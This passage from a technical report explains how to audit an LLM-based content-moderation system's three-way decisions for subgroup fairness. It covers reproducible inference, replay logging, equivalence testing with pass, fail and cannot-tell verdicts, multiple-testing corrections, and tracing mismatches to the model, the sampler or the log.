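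The main cause is the size of the batch. A server processes several requests together, and the number depends on how busy it is. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, divide up their sums differently for small and large batches to use all the cores. The same post can therefore get slightly different scores at quiet and busy times. Batch-invariant kernels give a request the same result in a batch of any size, but most standard kernels are not batch-invariant.

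The number format affects how large the differences are. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125. Suppose the scores for the three moderation options lie in that range, and rounding raises the score for removal by one step. Probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 per cent become about 18.8, 28.1 and 53.1 per cent. The boundaries between the options move by 0.0125 and 0.0312, so about 4.4 per cent of draws would give a different decision.

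### The Thinking Machines experiment

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The temperature was 0, which makes the model always choose the most probable token. The model still gave 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". The answers continued to diverge after that.

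Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the kernels for three operations with versions that always add numbers in the same order. In attention, for example, where the model relates each token to the earlier ones, a standard kernel might split 1,000 positions into four parts of 250, or into a different number of parts when the server is busier. The new kernel fixes the part size at 256, so it always splits 1,000 positions into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

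This made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Thinking Machines Lab had put little effort into optimising the code.

These differences can affect a one-token forced choice at only one point, compared with hundreds in a long answer. The risk is much greater if the model writes out its reasoning before it decides, because one different word near the start can lead to a different argument and shift the final probabilities by far more than 0.002.

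If the model reasons before it decides, the log should include the reasoning, so that the auditor can feed it back in and compare only the final probabilities. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks whole answers in a similar way. Over 98 per cent of tokens match when the original run and the check use the same seed, which makes the mismatches useful for diagnosis.

### Systems that repeat exactly

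LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a faster version of the same fix for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. LMSYS tested it by running the same prompts 50 times in batches of varying size and content. One prompt produced 18 distinct outputs in normal mode, but every prompt produced only one in deterministic mode. The average slowdown was 34.35 per cent with two of the three attention kernels tested, and larger with the third.

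SGLang's deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, so it can repeat random choices at temperatures above 0. It uses a hash function to turn the seed into random noise, adds the noise to the scores and picks the option with the highest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so each option is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. An auditor replaying such a system has to use the same method, because dividing the line from 0 to 1 into segments could give a different decision from the same seed.

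When LMSYS published these results, the mode worked only for dense models, which use the whole network for every token. This excluded mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network and include many of the largest open models. The mode also guaranteed identical results only on one or two GPUs. Later versions may have removed these limits. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it was still much slower than normal operation.

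EigenAI provides the largest test of exact repetition. Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines, for 10,000 runs in total. They hashed the prompt, scores and tokens of each run, and every hash matched those from the other runs of the same prompt. If the runs were independent, zero mismatches in 10,000 would put the mismatch rate below about 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the runs repeated the same prompts, so they are weaker evidence about new ones. Alves and colleagues work for the company that sells the service, so an independent test would be more convincing.

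An exact match depends on using the same hardware and software. No run on an H100 exactly matched the same run on an older A100, although the scores differed by only about 10⁻⁷. EigenAI therefore requires the same GPU type, software versions and driver versions for the original run and the check. Faulty memory also caused differences during testing, until Alves and colleagues made sure that the GPUs' error correction was on.

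A 0 per cent match in this strict sense could be harmless for moderation. If the scores for the three options differed by 10⁻⁷ on replay, the expected number of changed decisions among the 20,000 would be less than 0.01.

Exact repetition matters most when two parties who distrust each other disagree about a single result, because in deterministic mode any difference proves that something changed. The platform has to use that mode from the start. If it used ordinary kernels in October, turning on deterministic mode for the audit would make the reruns match one another but not necessarily the October log. A platform that logs its probabilities and draws can already check its sampler exactly, so it may decide that deterministic mode isn't worth a slowdown of a third.

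### What users of a commercial API can do

Many companies use models through another company's API instead of running them on their own servers. They can't choose the kernels or the batch size, and they have less and less control over the sampling.

OpenAI introduced a seed option in November 2023 but promised only "(mostly) consistent outputs" in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023). Each response also included a "system fingerprint", a code that changed when OpenAI changed its servers in ways that might affect the results. By November 2026, OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, listed both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, meaning developers should stop relying on them. OpenAI also warns there that the seed doesn't guarantee the same result.

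Google offers a similar seed setting but promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response. Google Cloud warns that small variations are possible even at temperature 0. If the user sets no seed, the system picks a random one.

A company can replay a decision without the provider's seed if it can get the model's probabilities. It can ask the model to answer with A, B or C, request the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and make the draw with its own code and key. Suppose the API returns 19 per cent for A, 28.5 per cent for B and 47.5 per cent for C, with the remaining 5 per cent on other tokens. Dividing each by 0.95 gives 20/30/50. The company can log these numbers and replay its own sampler exactly, even if the provider later changes the model.

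Only some models return log probabilities that can be logged. OpenAI's reference page describes an option that returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens with their log probabilities. But according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, returns no log probabilities and doesn't let users set the temperature. The Google Cloud page listed an option for log probabilities in its December 2025 version but not in its July 2026 version, though the option may still exist elsewhere in Google's API.

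In October 2026 OpenAI launched a Decisions API, which turns text and images into typed answers, so it seems well suited to forced choices. Its changelog entries don't mention seeds or probabilities, so a company should find out what it can log before using the API for decisions that need an audit.

If the company can't get the model's probabilities, it could ask the same question many times and count the answers, but this is expensive and imprecise. With 20 answers per post, the standard error of a 50 per cent share is 11 percentage points. The company could also ask the model to state a percentage for each option, then use those percentages to draw the decision at random. This would give it exact numbers to log, but they might not match how often the model would actually choose each option. For a system that has to pass a subgroup audit, an open model on the company's own servers is probably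 the better choice.

API users should also record the full model name and the time of every request. OpenAI's "chat-latest" name always points to the newest model of its kind, and OpenAI changed the model behind it three times between August and November 2026. A model's behavior can also change under a specific name. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, kept the models' names the same, and advised users to rerun their evaluations.

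### Privacy and retention

A log that allows full replay contains people's posts and, through the group table, possibly their language, religion or ethnic origin. The platform can reduce the privacy risk by keeping different parts of the record for different lengths of time.

To check the sampler and the group shares, the auditor needs only the probabilities, draws, decisions and group codes, not the text of the posts. The platform should keep these fields for at least five months, because group E needs that long to build up enough posts for certification. It should also keep them for posts that authors delete. If authors often delete labelled posts, a log without those posts would show too few labels.

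The auditor needs the text only to rerun the model, and doesn't have to rerun every post. If a random sample of 300 posts shows no unexplained mismatch, the rate of such mismatches among all posts is probably below 1 per cent. The auditor should choose the sample after the month has ended, so that the platform can't treat those posts differently. The platform can then delete the text of the other posts from the audit store.

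A random sample of 300 would include only about three posts from group E. To check that group properly, the auditor would need to keep most of its 200 posts. Members of the smallest group would then lose the most privacy, so the platform should limit who can read those texts and delete them as soon as the reruns finish.

Hashing a text or a name does not hide it from someone who can guess it. They can hash a list of likely short posts, such as "I agree", and look for matches in the log. OpenAI recommends that developers hash usernames or email addresses before sending them as identifiers, but anyone with a list of email addresses could hash those too. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The auditor will receive the key used for the seeds, so the platform should use a different key for these hashes.

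EigenAI encrypts every request and output. It splits the decryption key among several holders, who release their parts only to approved software in protected hardware. Outside auditors can check the signatures and hashes to confirm that a record hasn't changed, without reading anyone's text. But they can't tell from a hash whether the model removed a post or which group the post belonged to, so a subgroup audit still needs those fields in readable form.

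The platform also has to keep each version of the model, the prompt and the software for as long as it wants to rerun decisions. API users can't keep the model, because the provider decides when to withdraw it. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down four transcription models. After a shutdown, users can still check the logged draws and probabilities, but they can no longer test whether the model produced them.

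## Reaching a verdict for every subgroup

The platform needs to know whether each subgroup's true total variation distance (TV) from the target exceeds its tolerance of 0.05. A test for any difference is not enough, because it can flag a harmless gap in a large group and miss a serious one in a small group.

For each group, the auditor can reach one of three verdicts: within tolerance, outside tolerance, or cannot tell. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, use the same three in a protocol for auditing prices, calling them Pass, Fail and Insufficient Information. Under their rule, the firm has to show that it complies, so finding no violation isn't enough.

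Huang and Hooker tried the protocol on premiums quoted by 34 Illinois car insurers. All 34 failed, with premiums $34 to $158 a year higher in minority zip codes than in white zip codes of comparable risk. They present this as an illustration rather than a definitive audit, because they had only zip-code data and had to infer race.

### The test behind each verdict

Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, describe a procedure that gives these verdicts for a single quantity. Applied to the gap between a group's removal rate and its target, the rules are:

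- Within tolerance: the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5 percentage points.
- Outside tolerance: the whole 95 per cent confidence interval lies above +5 or below −5.
- Cannot tell: anything else.

The auditor uses a 90 per cent interval to pass a group and a 95 per cent interval to fail one, which limits the chance of a false pass and of a false fail to 5 per cent each. To pass a group, the auditor has to rule out both a gap above +5 and a gap below −5. The true gap can't be in both places, so a false pass requires an error in one particular test, and each test can use the full 5 per cent level. This gives a 90 per cent interval, with 5 per cent left on each side. A group can fail at either end, so the two ends have to share the 5 per cent, and leaving 2.5 per cent on each side gives a 95 per cent interval.

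With three options, TV equals the largest gap, so the auditor can use these rules to judge TV as well. The three gaps add up to zero, because every post added to one option is taken from another. The largest gap is therefore the same size as the other two combined, and TV is half the total size of all three. In group C of the example, the model leaves up 4 points too few, labels 4 points too few and removes 8 points too many. TV is half of 4 + 4 + 8, which is 8, the same as the gap for removals.

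TV is therefore at most 0.05 exactly when all three gaps lie between −5 and +5 percentage points. The auditor passes a group if all three 90 per cent intervals fit inside those limits, and fails it if any of the 95 per cent intervals lies wholly outside them. Passing needs no correction for testing three options.

A verdict of fail does not need a large correction, even though three options in two directions give six ways to fail. A group within tolerance can have at most two gaps at the limit, one at +5 and one at −5, with the third at zero. The risk of a false failure is therefore about 2 × 2.5 = 5 per cent, or slightly more in a very small group.

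With four options, the largest gap can be smaller than TV. Gaps of +3, +3, −3 and −3 points give a TV of 0.06, although no single gap exceeds 3 points. The auditor would also have to check the combined shares of pairs of options, for seven checks in all. Ten options would require 511 checks, so it is easier to test the distance directly. *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions* (2023) provides a test based on resampling for distances such as TV. Many earlier tests couldn't handle TV because the absolute values in its formula mean it is not differentiable everywhere.

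### The five groups

The platform's log for one month gives these results (the figures are invented). Every group has a target of 20/30/50, and the intervals are for the gap in removals, in percentage points:

| Group | Posts | Leave up / label / remove | TV | 90% interval | 95% interval | Differs significantly from target? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | 20.5 / 30.5 / 49 | 0.01 | −1.8 to −0.2 | −1.9 to −0.1 | No | Within |
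| B | 5,000 | 19 / 28 / 53 | 0.03 | 1.8 to 4.2 | 1.6 to 4.4 | Yes | Within |
| C | 2,000 | 16 / 26 / 58 | 0.08 | 6.2 to 9.8 | 5.8 to 10.2 | Yes | Outside |
| D | 800 | 14 / 30 / 56 | 0.06 | 3.1 to 8.9 | 2.6 to 9.4 | Yes | Cannot tell |
| E | 200 | 20 / 28 / 52 | 0.02 | −3.8 to 7.8 | −4.9 to 8.9 | No | Cannot tell |

Removals have the largest gap in every group (tied with another option in D and E), and the intervals for the other two options don't change any verdict. The significance column uses the chi-square test with a threshold of 5.99.

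Group B has a chi-square statistic of 18.2, so its decisions almost certainly differ from the target. But its removal rate is probably no more than 4.2 percentage points too high, and the platform had decided in advance to accept a gap of up to 5 points. Group B therefore meets the standard, and an auditor who failed it because the difference is statistically significant would send engineers to work on it unnecessarily.

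Group D has an even higher statistic, 20.2, and its measured TV of 0.06 is above the tolerance. The true gap in removals could still be 3 points or 9. Isager and Fitzgerald warn about results like this, which are significantly different from zero but not significantly within the limits. Such a result shows only that there is some effect, though researchers often take it as proof of a large one.

Group E has a lower measured TV (0.02) than group B, but too few posts to pass. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, states that in research generally, only an equivalence test or a similar interval-based method can support a claim that an effect is negligible.

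Across all 20,000 posts, the shares are 19.4/29.4/51.2. The TV is about 0.012, well within tolerance, so the overall figure doesn't reveal the problem in group C. The model removed 160 too many posts in group C but 120 too few in group A, which cancelled most of the excess.

The verdict on group C also depends on how precisely the platform knows the target, which the table treats as exactly 50 per cent. If that figure came from 1,000 independent human judgments, the 95 per cent interval for the gap would widen to between 4.2 and 11.8 points, and the verdict would change to "cannot tell". The platform would need about 2,200 judgments for group C to fail. Repeat posters would also widen the interval, even if the target were exact. With 200 users posting 10 times each and the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, it would run from just above 5.0 to 11.0 points, and the group would barely fail.

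### Judging several groups at once

Each test at the 5 per cent level can wrongly fail a group up to 5 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one wrong failure grows with the number of groups tested. If the platform split its posts into 30 cells and all of them were exactly at the tolerance, an auditor who tested each one at that level would wrongly fail at least one in about 79 per cent of audits. An auditor who wants to name the failing groups therefore needs to correct for the number of tests.

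The simplest correction is Bonferroni, which divides the significance level by the number of groups. With five groups, each is tested at 1 per cent instead of 5, so the auditor uses 99 per cent intervals to fail a group. Group C's interval then runs from 5.2 to 10.8 points, and the group still fails, though it wouldn't with the repeat posters. The chance of wrongly failing one or more groups is at most about 5 per cent.

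That protection makes real failures harder to detect as the number of groups rises. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure detects more of them but gives a weaker guarantee. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the average proportion of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly, counted as zero when an audit flags no groups.

The procedure uses each group's p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were exactly at the tolerance. Because a group can fail in two directions, the auditor doubles the smallest p-value among the options. For 30 groups at the 5 per cent level, the auditor ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/30, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/30, and so on. The auditor then flags every group up to and including the last one whose p-value meets its threshold.

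Suppose that five of the 30 cells have p-values of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008, and the others are all above 0.05. Bonferroni compares each p-value with 0.0017 and flags only the first cell. Benjamini-Hochberg compares the five smallest with 0.0017, 0.0033, 0.005, 0.0067 and 0.0083 respectively, and flags all five cells. In the five-group example the two methods agree, because C has a p-value of about 0.007 and no other group is close to failing.

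The choice between Benjamini-Hochberg and Bonferroni depends on what happens after the audit flags a group. Benjamini-Hochberg is better if engineers will only look for a fault, because one false lead among 20 does little harm. Bonferroni is easier to defend if a regulator will fine the platform for each flagged group.

An auditor who tests each group at the full 5 per cent level can make the single claim that every group is within tolerance without correcting for multiple tests. The auditor can make this claim only if every group passes. If group C is actually outside tolerance, it passes at most 5 per cent of the time, and requiring the other groups to pass as well can't raise that chance. Isager and Fitzgerald give the same reason for not correcting the two tests needed for a pass.

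Because every group must pass, a good system often fails to qualify for the claim. If each of five groups independently has an 80 per cent chance of passing, all five pass only 33 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent requires a chance of about 96 per cent for each group, which the platform has to account for when it plans its sample sizes.

A list of the individual groups that pass does need a correction, just as a list of failing groups does, because if several groups are really outside the limits, each has its own chance of a false pass. With a Bonferroni correction, the auditor would use 98 per cent intervals instead of 90 per cent ones. Group B's interval would then be 1.4 to 4.6 points, which is still inside the limits, so A and B can both stay on the list.

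### A published method and its guarantee

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) offer separate methods for certifying groups and for flagging them. They regard a false certificate as worse than a false flag, so they limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate, while for flags they limit the false discovery rate. Their certification method is less conservative than Bonferroni when groups overlap, as "women" and "women under 25" do, because it accounts for the overlap.

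The flagging method needs only a log of decisions and works as follows:

1. A program resamples the log several hundred times and recalculates every group's gap each time.
2. For each group, it finds the median size of the differences between the new gaps and the original one. Dividing this by 0.674 gives the group's standard error.
3. It subtracts the tolerance from the original gap, divides the result by the standard error, and converts that into a p-value.
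4. It applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the p-values.

Cherian and Candès prove that, in large samples, the false discovery rate stays at or below the level the auditor chose. They assume that the target is known exactly and that no group is vanishingly small or free of variation. They also assume that either the groups don't overlap or the outcome has only two values, such as removed or not removed. They expect the guarantee to hold more widely but don't prove it.

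The paper applies the method to COMPAS, a program that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. The audit used records of 6,781 people to look for groups whose false positive rate, the share of people who didn't reoffend who were rated high-risk, was more than 5 percentage points above average. The groups were combinations of race, sex and age. (The paper gives their number as 58 in one place and 48 in another.) With the false discovery rate limited to 10 per cent, the method flagged nearly every group of people under 25. Earlier work had found higher false positive rates for African-American defendants, and the audit found this disparity mainly among younger African-American defendants.

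In 1,000 trials on census data, the rate of false flags stayed well below the 10 per cent limit at every sample size. Certification was less reliable in small samples. In one simulation with the same limit, the auditor issued at least one false certificate in 17 per cent of trials with 400 observations and in 9.5 per cent of trials with 1,600. Group E's 200 posts are therefore too few to rely on the guarantee, even if they are enough for the group to pass.

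Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, instead treat falsely declaring a violation as the more serious error in a formal audit. They recommend using a lower confidence bound to certify a minimum disparity. For group C, that bound is the lower end of its interval, so the auditor can report a TV of at least 0.058.

For early warnings, where missing a problem is more serious, Tang and colleagues propose a second kind of test that raises more alarms. With their usual settings, its most sensitive version flags a group whose mismatch is exactly at the tolerance 12.6 per cent of the time, and a group well inside the tolerance 5 per cent of the time. That 5 per cent comes from comparing two random halves of the group's own data, so those alarms contain no information about the mismatch. An ordinary one-sided test at a level of 12.6 per cent would flag just as many groups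 at the tolerance and, given enough data, hardly any well inside it, so it seems the better choice for a simple check on shares.

### Groups too small to judge

A verdict of "cannot tell" should lead to more evidence, and the auditor has several ways to get it.

The simplest option is to use a longer window. If group D's shares stayed at 14/30/56, the 95 per cent interval for posts left up would fall entirely outside the limit after about 4,600 posts, or six months. During that time the model would remove 48 extra posts a month in group D, so the platform may prefer to investigate now. The auditor should fix the window's length in advance, because checking every month and stopping at the first clear result produces more false verdicts.

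The platform can also run the model on extra test cases. Group E would need about 650 in addition to its 200 posts to reach the 857 calculated earlier. New York City allows something similar under Local Law 144, which requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year. According to *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023), an employer may use test data if it has too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, but the published summary must explain why it used test data and how it obtained the data. The test cases need to resemble real posts. If engineers wrote 650 posts in standard spelling for a group that rarely uses it, a pass would be very weak evidence of how the model handles that group's real posts.

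*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends a different kind of evidence for groups too small to certify, including how the decision procedure works, which features it uses and how a protected attribute could affect the outcome. On the moderation platform, the auditor can average group E's logged probabilities and replay the sampler, as described earlier. If both checks pass, they are strong evidence about that month, even though the counts alone are inconclusive.

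#### Borrowing strength from other groups

A Bayesian calculation can add a probability to group E's "cannot tell" verdict. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) use one for small groups in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. It starts from a prior, which describes which shares are plausible before anyone sees the data, and updates it with the counts. If all possible shares are equally plausible at first, group E's 40, 56 and 104 posts give a probability of about 68 per cent that its TV is within 0.05. The auditor could publish that figure next to the verdict, but it is far too low for a pass.

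A hierarchical model goes further by learning what is plausible from the other groups. It pulls each group's estimate towards the average of all the groups, and pulls harder when the group has less data. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The weight on a group's own data is:

weight = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the typical spread of the true gaps across groups, and e is the standard error of the group's gap. In the example, the average gap in removals over the five groups is 3.6 points, and s is about 3. Group E has a standard error of 3.5, so its weight is 9 / (9 + 12.5), or about 0.42. The model therefore estimates the group's gap as 0.42 × 2 + 0.58 × 3.6 = 2.9 points instead of 2. The 90 per cent interval shrinks from 11.6 points wide to about 7.5 but still extends beyond the limit.

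Partial pooling can hide an unusual group. Suppose that, based on past months, the hierarchical model estimates that the average gap is zero and that groups typically differ by only 1 point. Then group E starts to remove 62 per cent of its posts. On its own data, the 95 per cent interval for its gap is 5.3 to 18.7 points, a clear failure. But the hierarchical model gives that data a weight of only about 0.08, so the estimated gap is 0.9 points, with a 90 per cent interval of −0.6 to 2.5. Group E would pass because the other groups' gaps are small.

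An auditor can use partial pooling to decide which small groups to examine first. The auditor should base each group's verdict on the model's decisions for that group alone, or at least report both the pooled and unpooled estimates and explain any large difference between them.

#### Leaving small groups out

Some rules let auditors leave small groups out of the comparison. Audits under Local Law 144 compare groups by impact ratio. For tools that select candidates, this is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, allows the auditor to omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the category's size and rate. Mufson and colleagues trace the 2 per cent figure to federal guidelines on employee selection.

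Under such a rule, the platform could exclude group E, which has 1 per cent of the posts, but not group D, which has 4 per cent.

The threshold is a share of the data, so it is a poor measure of how much evidence there is about a group. A worked example in the city's rules has 168 applicants and keeps a category of four men, because four is 2.4 per cent of 168. Three of the four scored above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1.00. If one of those three had scored below it, the ratio would have been 0.67. On a platform with a million posts, an auditor could exclude a group with 19,000, which is more than enough for a firm verdict. A platform could also exploit the rule by dividing group D into three topics of about 270 posts each, so that each falls below 2 per cent.

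Another common approach is to multiply each group's gap by its share of the posts. This has the same weakness as the weighted average of distances. Ferrara and colleagues cite the criticism that it protects small groups too little. Group E could have a TV of 0.50 and still score lower (0.005) than group B (0.0075).

The number of decisions is a better basis for a threshold than the share of the data. For removals, the platform could use the minimum of 271 calculated earlier, which is known before the audit starts. A group below that minimum should stay in the published table with its shares, intervals and the verdict "cannot tell", because otherwise its members could not know that nobody had been able to check.

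## Finding the cause of a mismatch

The log for group C shows 1,160 removals among 2,000 posts, but the target is 1,000. The model may give removal too much probability, the sampler may turn correct probabilities into wrong decisions, or the log may record something other than what the sampler drew. Retraining the model won't fix a bug in the sampler, so the platform needs to know which of these is the cause before it changes anything.

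### Dividing the excess between the links

The auditor first adds up the logged probabilities of removal for all 2,000 posts. The total is the number of removals that a correct sampler would make on average. If it differs from the target, the difference comes from the model. Any gap between the total and the number of removals in the log comes from chance, the sampler or errors in recording.

Suppose the probabilities add up to 1,150. The model then accounts for 150 of the 160 extra removals, and the auditor only has to check whether chance could explain the other 10. The standard error of the count is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) over the posts, where p is a post's logged probability of removal. If every p is 0.575, the gap in standard errors is:

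z = (1,160 − 1,150) / √(2,000 × 0.575 × 0.425) ≈ 10 / 22.1 ≈ 0.45

Chance easily produces a gap that small, so the evidence points to the model.

If the probabilities add up to 1,000 instead, the model matches the target and doesn't account for any of the 160 extra removals. With every p at 0.5, the standard error is 22.4 and z is about 7.2. Chance would almost never produce a gap this large, so the fault is in the sampler or the record.

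Two links can also fail at the same time. If the total were 1,080, the model would account for 80 extra removals and another 80 would remain unexplained, with a z of about 3.6.

The standard error is smaller when the removal probabilities vary between posts. If half the posts had a probability of 0.2 and half had 0.8, the standard error would be 17.9, and an unexplained excess of 160 would have a z-score of 8.9.

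Errors can cancel out in the total. If the sampler removed 80 too many satire posts and 80 too few spam posts, z for the whole group would be close to zero. The auditor should therefore repeat the calculation for each option and each type of post.

### When the model is the cause

If the model's expected removals total 1,150, the next step is to find which posts account for the excess. Suppose that group C has 1,000 satire posts and 1,000 spam posts, and that moderators would remove 20 per cent of the satire and 80 per cent of the spam, or 1,000 posts in total. The model's average probability of removal is 35 per cent for satire and 80 per cent for spam. All 150 extra removals come from satire, so engineers can look for what makes the model's probabilities too high for those posts.

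Auditors can also test whether the model ranks the options wrongly or is just too sure of its ranking, by looking for a single temperature that brings its probabilities close to the human shares. Jo tried this on opinion-poll questions with Llama-3.2 1B, a small open model. The average Wasserstein distance (W1) from the human answers fell from 0.22 to 0.17 with the best single temperature, so overconfidence explained less than a quarter of the error. Further training on human answers reduced the distance to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen.

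Retraining can cause new problems elsewhere, which is another reason to recheck every group afterward. When Jo trained the same model on answers from a game show, the model lost some of its creative ability.

### Three ways to read a model's distribution

A platform that can't log the model's probabilities has to estimate them in another way, and the available methods can disagree.

The token probabilities come from the model's scores for A, B and C just before it answers. Repeated draws estimate the same probabilities by asking the question many times and counting the answers. With the same settings, the two results should differ only by sampling error.

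If the model reasons before it answers, the probabilities logged in a single run can look very different from the split of decisions across repeated runs, because they depend on the reasoning in that run. Suppose that half of the runs on a post conclude that it should be removed and half that it should be labelled, and that each run gives its own conclusion a probability of 99 per cent. Every log line then shows near certainty, although the decisions split evenly. The z calculation is still valid, but comparing the average probability with the target becomes almost as noisy as counting decisions.

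A stated distribution is the model's answer to a different question, such as what percentage of moderators would remove a post. The model writes the percentages as text, and they need not equal its probabilities of choosing A, B or C.

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, compared stated distributions with repeated answers. They tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys on health, politics and values. In one method, the model stated a distribution three times and the researchers averaged the results. In another, it answered the question five times at a temperature of 0.7. In the third, it answered five differently worded versions of the question. They scored each result with the W1-based measure that Santurkar and colleagues used, on which 100 is a perfect match.

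Their main results cover one model from each of five families. On average, stated distributions scored 80.1, repeated answers 64.0 and reworded questions 64.1. Five answers are too few to tell whether models describe opinion better than they reproduce it, as these scores seem to show. With five draws, a model that sampled perfectly from a 20/30/50 distribution would score only about 84 on average because of sampling error. Noise of that size could account for much of the 16-point gap, and the low temperature also concentrates the answers on the leading option.

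Kambhatla and colleagues then used human answers to learn a correction for the models' shares. This improved the match in 94.8 per cent of combinations of survey, model and method, by 16.3 per cent on average, but made it worse for some demographic groups. Each correction covered all groups together, so it would adjust a 58 per cent share the same way for every group and couldn't fix an error specific to group C.

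After correction, stated distributions scored 86.2 when the prompt named a demographic group and 85.1 when it didn't. Most of the score therefore comes from matching the general shape of opinion, and very little comes from matching the differences between groups. A subgroup audit depends on those differences, so a high average score on such a test is weak evidence that a model will pass the audit.

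#### UnpredictaBench

Abaskohi and colleagues tested repeated draws on a larger scale with UnpredictaBench, a benchmark of 448 tasks. Of these, 238 describe a random process in words, and 160 give the model a short program and ask for a possible output. Another 30 describe situations such as network delays, and 20 ask for a random shuffle of a short list. The model answers each task 100 times at temperature 1, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the comparison of running totals mentioned earlier, checks the answers against 10,000 correct draws.

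The best model, Nemotron-3 Super 120B, passed 32.6 per cent of the tasks. GPT-4o passed 23.9 per cent, GPT-5.4 passed 15.2 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7 per cent. Size did not reliably predict the pass rate, since the tiny Qwen3.5-2B passed 17.7 per cent, more than GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These scores are low even though the test is lenient. A model fails only if the p-value is below 0.0001, which requires a gap of about 22 percentage points with 100 answers. Group C's 8-point excess of removals would pass easily.

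The shuffling tasks are the most relevant to forced choices. Abaskohi and colleagues scored only which item the model put first, so each task amounts to choosing one item with equal probability from a list of up to five. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none of these tasks, and Llama-3.2 1B passed 37 per cent.

Abaskohi and colleagues also compared Llama-3.2 1B's repeated draws with its token probabilities on two tasks, and the draws closely matched the probabilities. The poor draws came from the model's probabilities, so a better sampler wouldn't have helped.

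Reasoning made the relationship less predictable. With 20 answers per task, Qwen3.5-35B passed 17 per cent of the text and code tasks, but the numbers it considered while reasoning would have passed 47 per cent. Nemotron's final answers passed 84 per cent, while the numbers in its reasoning would have passed only 50 per cent. An auditor therefore can't infer the distribution of the answers from the reasoning text.

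### When the sampler is the cause

If the probabilities for group C add up to 1,000, the auditor checks whether the logged draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With ten equal bins, each bin should contain about 200 of the group's 2,000 draws. A chi-square statistic above 16.9 would be significant at the 5 per cent level.

The draws should also be independent of the subgroup. To check this, the auditor counts the draws in each bin for all five groups and tests whether the pattern is the same across groups. The threshold for this table is 51.0. The auditor can use the same method to check whether draws depend on the time of day, the server or the model's probabilities.

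These tests distinguish faulty random numbers from decisions that don't match the numbers drawn. If every post in group C has a removal boundary at 0.5 and the log contains 1,160 draws above it, the random numbers are wrong. The auditor can recompute them from the secret key to check whether they came from the agreed source. If only about 1,000 draws are above 0.5, the random numbers are fine, and about 160 of the logged decisions don't match their draws.

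The pattern of contradictions can reveal the bug. Suppose the system removes a post by default whenever the sampler takes too long, which happens for 16 per cent of group C's posts. The expected counts are then 336 left up, 504 labelled and 1,160 removed, close to the 320, 520 and 1,160 in the log. On replay, about 160 posts would have a draw below 0.5 and a logged removal, and none would have a draw of 0.5 or above and a different logged decision. Small numerical differences would instead cause mismatches in both directions, all with draws close to a boundary.

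Companies that run online experiments have long made this kind of check. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how eBay assigns users to versions of its site. A program hashes each user's identifier together with a seed and uses the result to put the user in one of 100 buckets, each of which should get 1 per cent of users.

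In 306 experiments with no known fault, the usual chi-square test raised 31 false alarms and eBay's test raised none. The chi-square test also raised alarms in 10.6 per cent of simulations with perfectly even buckets, so Nie and colleagues seem to have run it at a 10 per cent significance level. Their statistic is almost the same as chi-square when the differences are small, but the version eBay adopted raises an alarm only when the result is 1.5 times as high. The improvement probably comes mostly from this stricter threshold, so a platform that runs many automatic checks could get much the same benefit by using chi-square at a stricter level.

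Even a sound hash sometimes produces uneven buckets by chance, and eBay may then reassign users with a different seed. A platform under audit shouldn't do this, because it has committed to its key in advance.

### When the record is the cause

The auditor can check the log against a record outside it. If the log shows that the model removed a post, the site's own history should show the removal at the same time. Checking 100 of group C's contradictory lines this way would usually be enough to tell whether the sampler acted wrongly or the log recorded its action wrongly.

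The number of posts that entered the queue should also equal the number with a logged decision plus the number that failed with an error. If identifiers are sequential, any gaps show which log lines are missing.

Lost lines alone could explain group C's excess only if 2,320 posts arrived, because the 1,160 removals would then be half of the total. The log would have to be missing 320 lines, none of them removals. If the queue shows that only 2,010 posts arrived, lost lines can't be the main cause.

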